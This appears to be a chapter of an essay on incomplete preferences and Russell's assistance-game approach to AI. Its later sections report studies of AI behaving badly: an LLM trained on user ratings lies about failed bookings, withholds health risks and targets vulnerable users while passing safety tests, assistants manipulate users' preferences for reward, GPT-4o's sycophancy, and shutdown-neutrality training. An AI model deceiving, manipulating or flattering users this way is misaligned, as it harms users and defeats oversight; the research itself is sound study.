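Two utility functions are enough for the nurse's case. For example, one could assign utilities of 10 to A, 11 to A+ and 14 to B, while the other assigns 10, 11 and 7.

| Job | First function | Second function |
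|---|---|---|
| A (hospital, €40,000) | 10 | 10 |
| A+ (hospital, €40,500) | 11 | 11 |
| B (research abroad) | 14 | 7 |

Both functions put A+ above A, so she prefers A+ to A. One function puts B above both A and A+, and the other puts it below both, so B forms a gap with each, as the small-improvement argument requires. If the hospital raised her pay until the job was worth 15 on both functions, she would prefer it to B. Someone with gaps can therefore have orderly preferences and respond to large enough incentives. The functions have no weights, so U is not a probability distribution over them.

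Models that replace one utility function with a set of them usually keep transitivity. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental data on choice under uncertainty in which people violate completeness and transitivity together. It also finds that nobody has yet taken a model that relaxes both assumptions, put it into the standard form, and tested it. If this pattern of violations is common, models that keep transitivity will only partly repair the theory.

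### Looking for gaps in experiments

Experimenters have to distinguish a gap in preferences from a tie, and both from carelessness or a liking for leaving things to chance. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, turned the small-improvement argument into a laboratory task. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. One urn held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The other held a known mixture that went from all red to all black over 21 decisions, changing by five balls each time. In each decision, participants could choose an urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", which let a fair random device decide.

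If the unknown urn had one definite value for a participant, they could be truly indifferent in at most one decision, because five more winning balls would break the tie. About half of the participants ticked the option several times. When a certain payment replaced the unknown urn, hardly anyone ticked the option more than once, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

But some people may like to let chance decide. For the published article, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) added a task to distinguish this motive from incomplete preferences. Among the participants whose choices did not fit the standard models, about half behaved as incomplete preferences predict, a third seemed to prefer randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. The clear cases of incomplete preferences were therefore roughly a quarter of all participants, half as many as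 the first design suggested.

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) ran a stricter test. Their 218 subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each shape, subjects also stated the lowest probability of winning at which they would take a lottery instead of the bet. They could give a range instead of a single probability, and if the lottery's probability fell within that range, a coin toss decided between the lottery and the bet.

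Suppose someone gives a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both shapes, and the lottery wins with probability 54 per cent. By their answers, they are content to toss a coin between the lottery and the bet on the left shape when they could simply take the lottery, and likewise for the right shape. An equal mixture of these two coin tosses gives them the lottery half the time and a bet on a randomly chosen shape the other half. One of the shapes must be larger, so the random bet wins half the time, and the whole mixture wins with probability ½·54 + ½·50 = 52 per cent. If the person had complete preferences and liked hedging, they would have to find this 52 per cent chance at least as good as a 54 per cent chance of the same prize.

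Halevy and colleagues found that 73 per cent of subjects at least once made choices that even very general models of complete preferences with a taste for hedging could not explain, and 42 per cent did so in three or more rounds. Among subjects who passed all three checks with obvious answers, the shares were 62 and 30 per cent. These violations were more common with a pair of rectangles (28 per cent of subjects) than with a pair of squares (19 per cent), although people judged both pairs about equally well. Comparing rectangles means weighing length against width, so this result fits the idea that gaps in preferences arise when options differ in more than one respect.

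Both experiments leave out uncertainty about a person's values, which matters most to the assistance game. Everyone in them wanted more money but could not judge the exact chance of winning it. A machine with a good camera could remove that difficulty by measuring the shapes, without learning anything about the person's values.

Nielsen and Rigotti also looked for gaps in tastes. They asked 639 people to compare pairs of gambles whose payouts depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, people could rank one gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or say they did not know how they ranked them. An algorithm learned from the rankings, ignoring every "don't know", and chose between two further gambles on the person's behalf. This gave people a reason to rank only the pairs they were sure of.

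Thirty-nine per cent of people said at least once that they did not know, but this answer came up in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. The same experiment with known probabilities gave almost the same share of people, 37 per cent, so uncertain beliefs cannot be the main cause. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of these gaps in preference to imprecise tastes, which here means that people are unsure how much risk they like. People tended to report ties between similar gambles and gaps between dissimilar ones.

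To check that people understood the difference, Nielsen and Rigotti gave another 200 participants gambles with missing information. In the table, x and y stand for unknown amounts of money.

| Comparison (payout if not a verb, payout if a verb) | Ranked one higher | Exactly the same | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($14, $x) and ($14, $x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| ($14, $x) and ($8, $x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
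| ($14, $x) and ($14, $y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| Two gambles with payouts given as complicated formulas | 46% | 6% | 48% |

People do not use "don't know" to mean that two options are tied. In this version of the experiment, 76 per cent answered "don't know" at least once, and Nielsen and Rigotti infer that gaps in preferences are more common in complex choices than in their main experiment. But people who lack information about a gamble may know exactly what they want from it, so the higher figure is weaker evidence about tastes.

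### What forced choices reveal

A forced choice may not reveal a preference, though a traditional economist might say that the nurse will have to pick a job and that she prefers whichever one she picks. Nielsen and Rigotti gave the same participants the same pairs without the options to report a tie or a gap. These forced choices violated transitivity in 4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.7 per cent for the strict preferences participants stated when free to abstain. Participants also reversed 14 per cent of those strict preferences when forced to choose. If every reversal is a sign of a gap, 98 per cent of participants have at least one gap.

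That figure is probably too high, because a slip or a change of mind can also produce a reversal, as Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge. They found that the questions on which some people reversed themselves were largely the ones on which others reported gaps (correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two halves of the experiment), which supports their reading. But hard questions would cause both more slips and more hesitation even if everyone had a complete ranking.

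The preferences people express also depend on how they are asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues in which 48 per cent of 104 people picked a particular one of two options when they had to choose directly. Another 170 people instead gave the value that would make the two options equally good, and only 12 per cent of their answers favoured the same option. A machine that learned from the direct choices would reach different conclusions about the same population than one that learned from the matching values, and neither set of answers is obviously the true one.

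Treating every choice as a decisive judgement also hides why people hesitated. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) takes an example from interviews about who should receive a kidney. One patient would live ten more years and has a dependent, while the other would live twenty more years and has none. Someone might find the two claims equally strong, or feel torn because the claims rest on different values. The paper argues that indifference shows where a person is flexible and conflict shows where they find a question morally difficult, but a forced answer makes both look like endorsement of the chosen patient's claim.

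Other experiments suggest that many people come close to having a utility function when the choices are familiar. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose one or more items from each of 50 menus of gift cards. For 100 of them, ignoring at most 15 of the 50 decisions made the rest consistent with maximising a utility function that allows ties. This tolerance is generous, but simulated people who chose at random needed at least 25 deletions. By contrast, *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) studied choices among headphones and let some participants put off a decision for a small cost. For most of those who did, incomplete but transitive preferences explained their behaviour better than ordinary utility maximisation. Halevy and colleagues object that people may defer for reasons other than being unable to rank the options, such as wanting to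 keep their options open.

Gift cards and small gambles are far from the complete futures that people must rank under Russell's definition. The closest evidence comes from Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*. They asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations. At least once, 26 per cent answered "Don't know", and these respondents tended to take longer over their answers. Burone and Decancq leave open whether the cause is unfamiliar trade-offs, preferences not yet formed or values with no common scale. Russell's approach could handle unfamiliar trade-offs by helping people learn, but it has no similar remedy for values that lack a common scale.

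### The money pump

Defenders of completeness can accept all this evidence and argue that gaps in preferences are a defect that a rational person would correct. Their best-known argument is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards. Suppose the nurse has accepted A+, the hospital job at €40,500. Someone offers her B in exchange, and since she doesn't prefer A+ to B, she may accept. They then offer her A, the same hospital job at €40,000, and since she doesn't prefer B to A either, she may accept that too. She has traded A+ for A and lost €500 a year, although neither the jobs nor her preferences have changed.

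Nothing forced her to make either trade, so the example shows only that her preferences allow the loss. Johan Gustafsson, who gives the fullest recent defence of completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), thinks that someone's preferences are not fully rational if they can make a series of choices, each rationally permitted, and end up with a loss they could see coming.

Elliott Thornley replied in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that the nurse can keep her gap and avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one she previously turned down. After trading A+ for B, she would refuse A, because it is worse than the A+ she gave up. She can still accept any job that is not worse than A+, so she never has to act against a preference. Sami Petersen formalised this approach in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) and proved that an agent who follows it avoids dominated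 outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite both writers to support their view that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility.

Gustafsson's objection to such policies depends on a principle called decision-tree separability, which holds that what is rational now depends only on the options still ahead. Suppose a second nurse has the same preferences and also holds B, but was never offered A+. Both nurses can now take A. Thornley's policy forbids the first nurse to take it but allows the second to, although they have the same preferences and the same options ahead. If separability holds, this difference is arbitrary and the policy fails.

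Thornley and Petersen must therefore assume that a rational person may let past refusals limit present choices. This seems reasonable for someone with gaps in their preferences, since those preferences do not settle what to do and taking past refusals into account protects them from loss. Someone with complete preferences does not need this protection, so they lose nothing by accepting the principle that past refusals should not affect present choices. A person who doubts completeness has little reason to accept that principle. But the policy works only for those who remember what they turned down, and people forget offers or fail to recognise an old one in a new form.

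Once the nurse has turned down A+ for B, the policy requires her to refuse the hospital job at any salary below €40,500, as if she preferred B to it. After enough refusals, she might act almost as though she had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it is limited, especially when the agent does not know which choices lie ahead. If it went far enough, a utility function would predict her later choices well, but its accuracy would depend partly on the order in which the offers arrived.

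*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) defends completeness with a dominance principle rather than an appeal to exploitation, and Aumann's framework has an odd consequence of this type. Suppose the nurse has a further offer from a village clinic, worth 7 on her first utility function and 14 on her second. A is worth 10 on both, so she has no preference between A and the clinic, and she has none between A and B either. But a coin toss between B and the clinic is worth 10.5 on both functions, so she prefers the toss to A. However the coin lands, she will hold a job that she does not prefer to A, and someone who accepts gaps has to explain why she should want the toss.

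Even a successful argument for completeness would give a machine little guidance, because it would show that the nurse ought to have a ranking but not which one. She could escape the pump by deciding that B is better than A+, worse than A, or somewhere between them. She might eventually settle this herself, perhaps by working out how to weigh the two kinds of work, but until then a machine with a single payoff function has to choose a ranking for her.

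Burone and Decancq show how much can depend on the way someone fills it. They measure a life by the income that would be equally good for the person if their health and social relations were perfect. For someone with gaps, this gives a range from L to H, and under four simple axioms the only way to turn the range into a number is

w = (1 − α)·L + α·H,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the axioms leave open. If one life is worth between €1,500 and €2,500 a month to a person and another is worth exactly €1,900, the second life comes out ahead when α is 0 and the first when α is 0.5. In the Dutch data, only 42 per cent of the people in the worst-off tenth at α = 0 were still there at α = 1. The respondents' own preferences do not determine α, so whoever builds the measure has to choose it.

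## Whether uncertainty can stand in for a missing ranking

Supporters of the program can reply that the nurse with two job offers has a ranking she does not yet know or has not worked out. The machine can then treat her ranking like any other unknown feature of θ and assign a probability to each ranking she might have.

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) notes that incomplete preferences may come from incomplete beliefs, incomplete tastes or both. The reply works well when the nurse's beliefs are incomplete, since she can learn more about the jobs. When her tastes are incomplete, it requires the further assumption that there is already a fact about how she weighs the things she cares about, or would weigh them after reflection.

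Reflection may not supply such a fact. Suppose a long talk with a friend who emigrated would lead her to rank the job abroad highest, while an equally honest talk with her old colleagues would lead her to rank the hospital highest. If her conclusion depends on which conversation she has first, then there is no single ranking she would reach on reflection.

### A distribution or a set

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Call staying A and moving B, and suppose that on freedom and security A scores (10, 2) and B scores (2, 9). If the person gives freedom a weight of w and security a weight of 1 − w, the utilities are

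U(A) = 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

U(B) = 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w.

The two are equal when w is 7/15, or about 0.47. Suppose the person's words and actions are consistent with any weight between 0.3 and 0.7.

A machine of the kind Russell proposes puts a probability distribution over the possible weights. If the distribution is uniform, the average weight is 0.5, which gives A an expected utility of 6 and B an expected utility of 5.5, so the machine picks A.

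The alternative is the rule that fitted the nurse's choices, a set of utility functions that must all agree before one option counts as better. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) identifies which preferences over lotteries fit this rule. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) extends the result to any list of outcomes, even an infinite one. The preferences must be transitive and satisfy the independence axiom and a continuity condition. If there are too many outcomes to list, the continuity condition must be stronger.

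| Option | Utility at w = 0.3 | Utility at w = 0.7 | Average over all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (stay) | 4.4 | 7.6 | 6 |
| B (move) | 6.9 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| B with both scores raised by 0.6 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 6.1 |

Under the unanimity rule, neither A nor B is better, because a person who cares mostly about security would move and one who cares mostly about freedom would stay. If both of B's scores rise by 0.6, the machine with the distribution switches to B, but the functions in the set still rank the options differently. Both scores would have to rise by more than 3.5 for every function to rank B higher, or fall by more than 2.5 for every function to rank A higher. Between those limits, neither option is better under the unanimity rule, as the small-improvement argument requires. Averaging over the distribution gives the machine a complete ranking however unsure it is about the weight, with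 a tie only when both of B's scores rise by exactly 0.5.

Averaging never goes against a preference the person has, because if every function in the set ranks one option higher, so does any average of them. The two models differ only where the person has no preference, and there someone has to choose anyway. But besides making that choice, the machine with the distribution will give up as much as half a point of the person's utility to replace B with A, although the person does not prefer A, and it will favor the same kind of option whenever a similar choice comes up.

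Which option it favors also depends on its prior. It would choose B under any belief with an average weight below 7/15. Evidence can correct a bad prior if the person has a true weight, but without one, no prior is more accurate than another.

Averaging also requires a common scale for the different utility functions, which can't be derived from the person's preferences. Leonetti shows that preferences determine the set of functions only up to certain changes, which include multiplying any function by a positive number. In the example, the simple average of only the two functions at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 is 6 for A and 5.5 for B. Doubling the first function changes none of the preferences in the set model, but the averages become 8.2 for A and 8.95 for B, so the machine chooses B instead of A. A designer can fix the scales by convention, as I did by making the weights add up to one, but then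 which country the machine recommends depends partly on that convention.

### Uncertainty that no evidence can settle

Russell concedes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that uncertainty about objectives averages out into a definite objective unless more evidence about them may arrive. In the case of the two countries, such evidence can arrive only if the person has a weight to reveal.

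Suppose first that there is a true weight and the person can report it. The machine assigns a 42 per cent chance to the weight being below 7/15, in which case B is better than A by 1.25 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.42 × 1.25, or about 0.52, and raises the expected result from 6 to 6.52. The machine should ask if the time and trouble of answering matter less to the person than that gain.

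Now suppose there is no true weight. Asking then has no value as evidence, but the machine will still calculate a value of 0.52, because every hypothesis it considers includes a true weight. If the person picks a country only because the machine requires an answer, the machine will treat the choice as evidence of a preference that did not exist. If the designers told it that no evidence was possible, it would pick A without asking. Letting the person decide might still be right, because it is their life, but the calculation does not include that reason.

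*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will also look irrational to the machine, because they may choose at random and reverse themselves when the same options return. Suppose the person picks A half the time against B, and also half the time against an improved B. The Boltzmann rule can predict both results only with β = 0, so the machine will infer that the person is a poor judge and may overrule them on choices between options that their preferences don't rank.

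Some hesitation does fit the program's account. The same paper describes a person who has one utility function but cannot tell two options apart unless their utilities differ by more than some threshold. If a machine guesses wrongly for this person, they lose no more utility than the threshold, so guessing is safe if the threshold is small. In the choice between the two countries, the person could lose as much as 3.5 points from a wrong guess if the weight turned out to be 0.7, so a small threshold cannot explain the hesitation.

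The paper also simulated 1,000 people, each of whom gave the machine 30 noisy comparisons. A machine that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility function never deferred to them, as Russell's argument for uncertainty predicts. But each simulated person had one utility function, so deferring always gave the machine access to a real ranking, though a noisy one.

### Waiting for a preference to form

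The program has a better answer, which does not require the person to have a ranking now. People often form a preference by visiting a place or living with a question for a year. The machine can treat its distribution as a forecast of the weight the person will eventually settle on. Evidence about that weight will arrive, so Russell's averaging argument no longer applies. According to Leonetti, one can similarly read the set model's utility functions as the tastes a person thinks they might have in the future.

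On this approach, keeping both countries open has a definite value. If the person will settle on a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, with every value equally likely, a machine that waits can expect 6.52 instead of 6. It should accept a loss of up to 0.52 to keep both open, for example by extending a visa or keeping a lease. If it assigns only an even chance to the person ever settling, and would otherwise choose A, the gain from waiting is half as large. This fits well with Russell's claim that a machine ignorant of someone's preferences will widen their options.

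A machine can't wait indefinitely, because offers expire and doing nothing for long enough amounts to staying. Waiting can also hinder the person from forming a preference. If Chang is right that people sometimes create a reason by committing themselves, a machine that keeps every alternative available may make commitment harder. Someone who could move back at any time may never make the friends or learn the language that would have settled the question.

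A more serious difficulty is that the machine may be able to affect which weight the person settles on. Suppose it also chooses what they read and whom they meet, and can lead them to a weight of 0.7. Staying would then be worth 7.6 by their new standard, compared with an expected 6.52 if the machine leaves them alone. A machine that scores the outcome by the person's eventual weight therefore gains 1.08 by making them care more about freedom. It could instead lead them to a weight of 0.3, but moving would then be worth only 6.9. The machine thus has a reason, unrelated to what the person wants, to make them value freedom more.

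Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a machine which regards certain careers or forms of society as best might steer people towards them before those people have formed a preference. Someone who already had a weight of 0.4 could complain that the machine had changed it. A person with a gap has no earlier weight to point to, so it is harder to say what the machine has done wrong. The machine cannot avoid all influence either, because even arranging a visit or asking a pointed question may affect what the person comes to want.

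### Machines that keep the gap

If filling in a missing ranking causes these problems, the machine could leave it missing. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley made an early case for this in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). He started from conflicts in population ethics, but he compared the same two models: incomplete rankings and probability distributions over complete ones. He noted that learning systems tend to treat a person's failure to choose as either no information or a near tie. He thought they should sometimes recognise that the person is torn between objectives that cannot be traded off.

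His theorems show how each model handles conflicting convictions. Suppose someone is convinced that X is better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X. Every complete ranking violates at least one of these convictions, so a machine with a distribution over complete rankings must assign at least one of them a probability of 1/3 or more of being wrong. A machine with an incomplete ranking can avoid contradicting any of them only by leaving at least two of the three comparisons open.

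The main difficulty with an incomplete ranking is deciding what to do when it doesn't rank the available options. Eckersley lists several responses: do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or do research that might break the tie. He considers none of them ideal. Asking may produce no answer, as with the two countries, and doing nothing favours whatever is already happening.

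He finds distributions more flexible, partly because they allow rules other than averaging. A machine could take the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise ask. In the example, A has a 58 per cent chance of being better and B has 42 per cent, a lead of 16 points, so a machine that required a lead of 20 would ask. A machine that required a lead of 100 would act only when practically every weight in the range favoured the same option, much like the set model. Uncertainty can therefore reproduce a preference gap, but only if the machine sometimes does not maximise expected utility, and the assistance game requires that it always does.

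Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines with gaps in their rankings would represent people's preferences more faithfully and would be safer. If an assistant's reward depends on the instructions it receives, and it cares about its total reward, it has an incentive to persuade the user to give it easier instructions. They suggest giving the assistant a complete ranking of the ways a given series of tasks could go, but no ranking between one series of tasks and another. It would then try to do each task well without a reason to influence which tasks it gets.

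This proposal builds on Thornley's work on the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful machine that does not resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an attempt by Cullen and colleagues to train agents with such gaps in their preferences. The agents move around a grid collecting coins and can lengthen the game by moving onto a button. The aim is an agent that prefers one history to another only when both are the same length. A score called Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible game length. Another score, Usefulness, compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. An agent that scores well on both would collect coins efficiently but have no preference for a longer game, which removes one reason to resist shutdown.

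Designers choose these gaps for safety, so they may differ from the gaps needed to represent a person's preferences faithfully. Someone whose assistant is halfway through an urgent task may strongly prefer that it keep running, while the assistant is neutral about when it stops. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes dealing with shutdown another way, by giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority over every other task. This means dropping the continuity axiom.

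Safety arguments do not clearly favour incomplete preferences over uncertainty either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that uncertainty about the utility function may be enough to prevent dangerous incentives, and that it is unclear how to engineer incomplete preferences at scale. Eckersley conjectures that powerful machines with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless they threaten a wide range of objectives. He has not proved this, and the conjecture covers uncertainty expressed as a probability distribution as well as incomplete preferences.

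*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reports the most relevant test for machines that copy a person's own gaps. A simulated person had two utility functions and could keep more than one option when the functions disagreed about which was best. From 100 such choices, the machine recovered both functions, up to changes that would leave every choice the same, by maintaining a probability distribution over pairs of utility functions. A supporter of the program could adopt this approach by having θ select a set of functions instead of one, so that the machine's uncertainty includes where the person's gaps lie. The simulation was an easy case, because the machine was given the number of functions and the rule the person used to choose.

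This version of the program would need new proofs, since the payoff is no longer always a single number. The problem arises in the paper even for a person who has one utility function but cannot tell two similar options apart. Deferring to this person has a set of possible payoffs. The machine may defer if it compares the best of them with its alternatives, but not if it compares the worst. The person's preferences do not determine which comparison it should use.

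The exact range of weights is also hard to justify. If it ran from 0.5 to 0.7 rather than 0.3 to 0.7, every function would favour A and the gap would disappear. A machine that replaces one unknown weight with a range must learn two endpoints, and a person who cannot say how much freedom matters to them will probably find it no easier to say where the range begins.

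## Preferences that change and can be manipulated

Someone who can rank every option today may rank them differently in ten years. The basic assistance game rules this out by holding θ fixed, and in the bandit model a person's choices change only because they learn more about tastes they already have. But many changes in what people want are changes in the tastes themselves, and a machine that serves someone for years will cause some of them.

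### Six reasons for giving up an ambition

Suppose a violinist once wanted to play in a professional orchestra and no longer does. Her preference could have changed in at least six ways:

- Drift: the wish faded over ten years, and she can't point to any event or reason.
- Learning: she played with an orchestra for a season and found that she hates touring. She wants the same things from life as before but knows more about what the job offers.
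- Chosen self-change: she decided that the ambition was making her envious, and took up teaching in order to stop caring about it.
- Adaptation: she failed three auditions and came to think that orchestral life was dull anyway.
- Transformative experience: she had a child and began to care about different things, in a way she could not have imagined beforehand.
- Manipulation: her teacher wanted to keep her as his unpaid assistant, and belittled her playing until she stopped wanting a career on stage.

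In every case, a machine that watches her behaviour sees her stop applying for orchestral jobs, but what it ought to do depends on why she stopped. If she has learned that she hates touring, it should stop sending her advertisements for these jobs. If her teacher has manipulated her, a good friend would tell her so and encourage her to play for someone else.

The philosopher Jon Elster described adaptation in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that calls the grapes it cannot reach sour. Unlike chosen self-change, adaptation happens without the person deciding on it. Elster suggested that an adapted preference tends to reverse when the options improve, whereas one learned from experience lasts. If an orchestra offered the violinist a place and her old wish returned, she had probably adapted. Russell's approach could help reveal such cases, since he expects an uncertain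 machine to widen people's options. But after twenty years the wish may never return, even if the failed auditions ended it.

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people deciding whether to have a child cannot work out the expected utility of having one, because they don't know what it will be like for them and because it may change what they care about. A machine might do better by learning from thousands of similar people. If 85 per cent of them were glad to have become parents, it could forecast that a violinist deciding whether to have a child would be glad too. But parenthood helped to form the preferences by which those people judged it. Even if the violinist knows how she would probably feel afterwards, she still has to decide whether that should count now, when she cares about other things.

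### The incentive to change people

Russell lists as an open problem the danger that a machine will change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. This can happen whenever the machine is rewarded for their future satisfaction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose reward functions can change and gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continual encouragement does. The assistant therefore learns to soothe her worries, and she ends up content with a poor diet.

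Suppose Alice rates the assistant every week. While she worries about her health, it can get at most 6 out of 10, because its reminders annoy her. If it soothes her instead, she gives it 3 a week for the first four weeks because it is ignoring her request, then 9 a week once she stops worrying. Over n weeks (for n of 4 or more), reminding her earns 6n points, and soothing her earns 4·3 + 9·(n − 4) = 9n − 24. Soothing earns more when n is greater than 8, and over a year it earns 444 points, compared with 312 for reminding. The assistant isn't penalized for changing Alice's preferences, because she gives the later scores according to her new ones.

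In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell suggests that social media feeds may be contributing to polarisation and extremism in many countries by changing their users in this way. The mechanism is easy to demonstrate, but Russell and his co-authors acknowledged in a 2022 study that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

A defender of the program can reply that these feeds have a fixed objective, whereas an assistance machine would treat clicks only as evidence of what the user wants. In the basic assistance game, the machine would also gain nothing by changing Alice, because every meal is scored by the θ she started with. This does protect Alice, but only because the game assumes that θ never changes, not because the machine is uncertain about it.

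### A simulated recommender

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a colleague (2022) tested both the incentive and a way to counter it in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated users who see a selection of items at each step and choose one. A list of numbers u represents the user's tastes, another list x describes the item, and the item's value to the user is the dot product u·x, which is large when the item suits those tastes. Users choose by a version of the Boltzmann rule.

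What users see also affects what they want next. In the simulation, users gradually move towards tastes they expect to be easier to satisfy, an idea the researchers adapted from economics. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose more predictably than other users. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

To discourage this, they compared each user with a version of the same user whose tastes had changed only in ways they considered safe. Their measure of distance is

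D = Σ E[x·u − x·u_safe],

where u stands for the tastes the user has under the recommender, u_safe for the tastes in the comparison, and the sum runs over all the steps. If the changed user values a video at 8 and the comparison user would have valued it at 1, that video adds 7 to the distance. They used two comparisons. In one, the user keeps their initial tastes. In the other, the user's tastes develop "naturally", which the researchers approximated with a feed of random items. The penalised recommender had to choose items that scored well by the user's current, initial and natural tastes together, with equal weight on each.

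The table shows the total value of the chosen items by each standard, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but the items it recommended had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction but by less, so a short planning horizon reduces the problem without removing it. The penalty almost reversed the pattern, but it also cut engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree.

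A real company cannot observe tastes directly, so the researchers trained a neural network on simulated records of what users saw and chose. They then used the network in place of the users to train new recommenders. The penalty still worked, raising the value of the items by initial tastes from −1.24 to 5.61. But the network overestimated the value of the unpenalised long-term recommender in the table, putting it at 1.28 by initial tastes when the true value was −0.08. A company that relied on such a network might miss some of the harm.

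In this study, the researchers could measure preferences directly because they had written them into the simulation. They chose a set-up in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that real platforms may not have this property. The penalty also depends on a judgement about which changes are safe. Even the "natural" tastes drifted, though in the opposite direction to the unpenalised recommenders' influence. Penalising departures from either baseline will discourage good changes as well as bad ones, and the researchers say they do not want a system that actively keeps people's tastes as they are.

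### Language models trained to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on users' ratings instead of clicks. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds of the new training, it learned several harmful strategies.

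In one setting, the user asks the model to book a flight, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The trained model would claim that it had booked the flight, or suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, the user can't decide whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more of the simulated users went ahead. These results show that the model changed what users believed about the booking and what they did after getting advice, but not that it changed what they wanted.

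Most people might not reward this behaviour, so Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded it. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character. It encouraged their drug use or violence while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language could not distinguish this model from the original.

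Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures and instead talked users out of booking. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues call the smoking set-up unrealistic because the simulated user always enjoys the harmful choice. Their training worked only over one or two messages. With conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the model did not become much more harmful. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to exploit ratings, but it provides little evidence about slow changes in a person's character.

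It also supports Russell's view that a machine should not treat a signal from people as its objective. An assistance machine would treat a thumbs-up as evidence about θ. With a good error model, it would learn little from the approval of someone who rewards encouragement to take drugs. But the error model has to identify the people whose approval is misleading, and an ordinary training method produced a model that identified the same people and exploited them.

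A milder version of this problem reached real users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The programmer Simon Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's explanation that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

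OpenAI's account describes the model's behaviour but includes no measurements of its effect on users' beliefs, choices or preferences. The company could act within days because the flattery was obvious. A model that changed people slowly and left them pleased with the result would produce far fewer complaints.

### Persuasion in experiments with real people

Suppose a salesman persuades someone to buy an electric car. The buyer may now believe that it costs less to run. They may have chosen it because the salesman showed them nothing else. Or they may have come to care more about emissions. All three lead to the same purchase, but the buyer's preferences over outcomes have changed only in the last case.

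In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured attitudes and one kind of choice across almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader, and rated it again. In the first experiment, AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave about 15p more on average after talking to AI than after talking to professional fundraisers.

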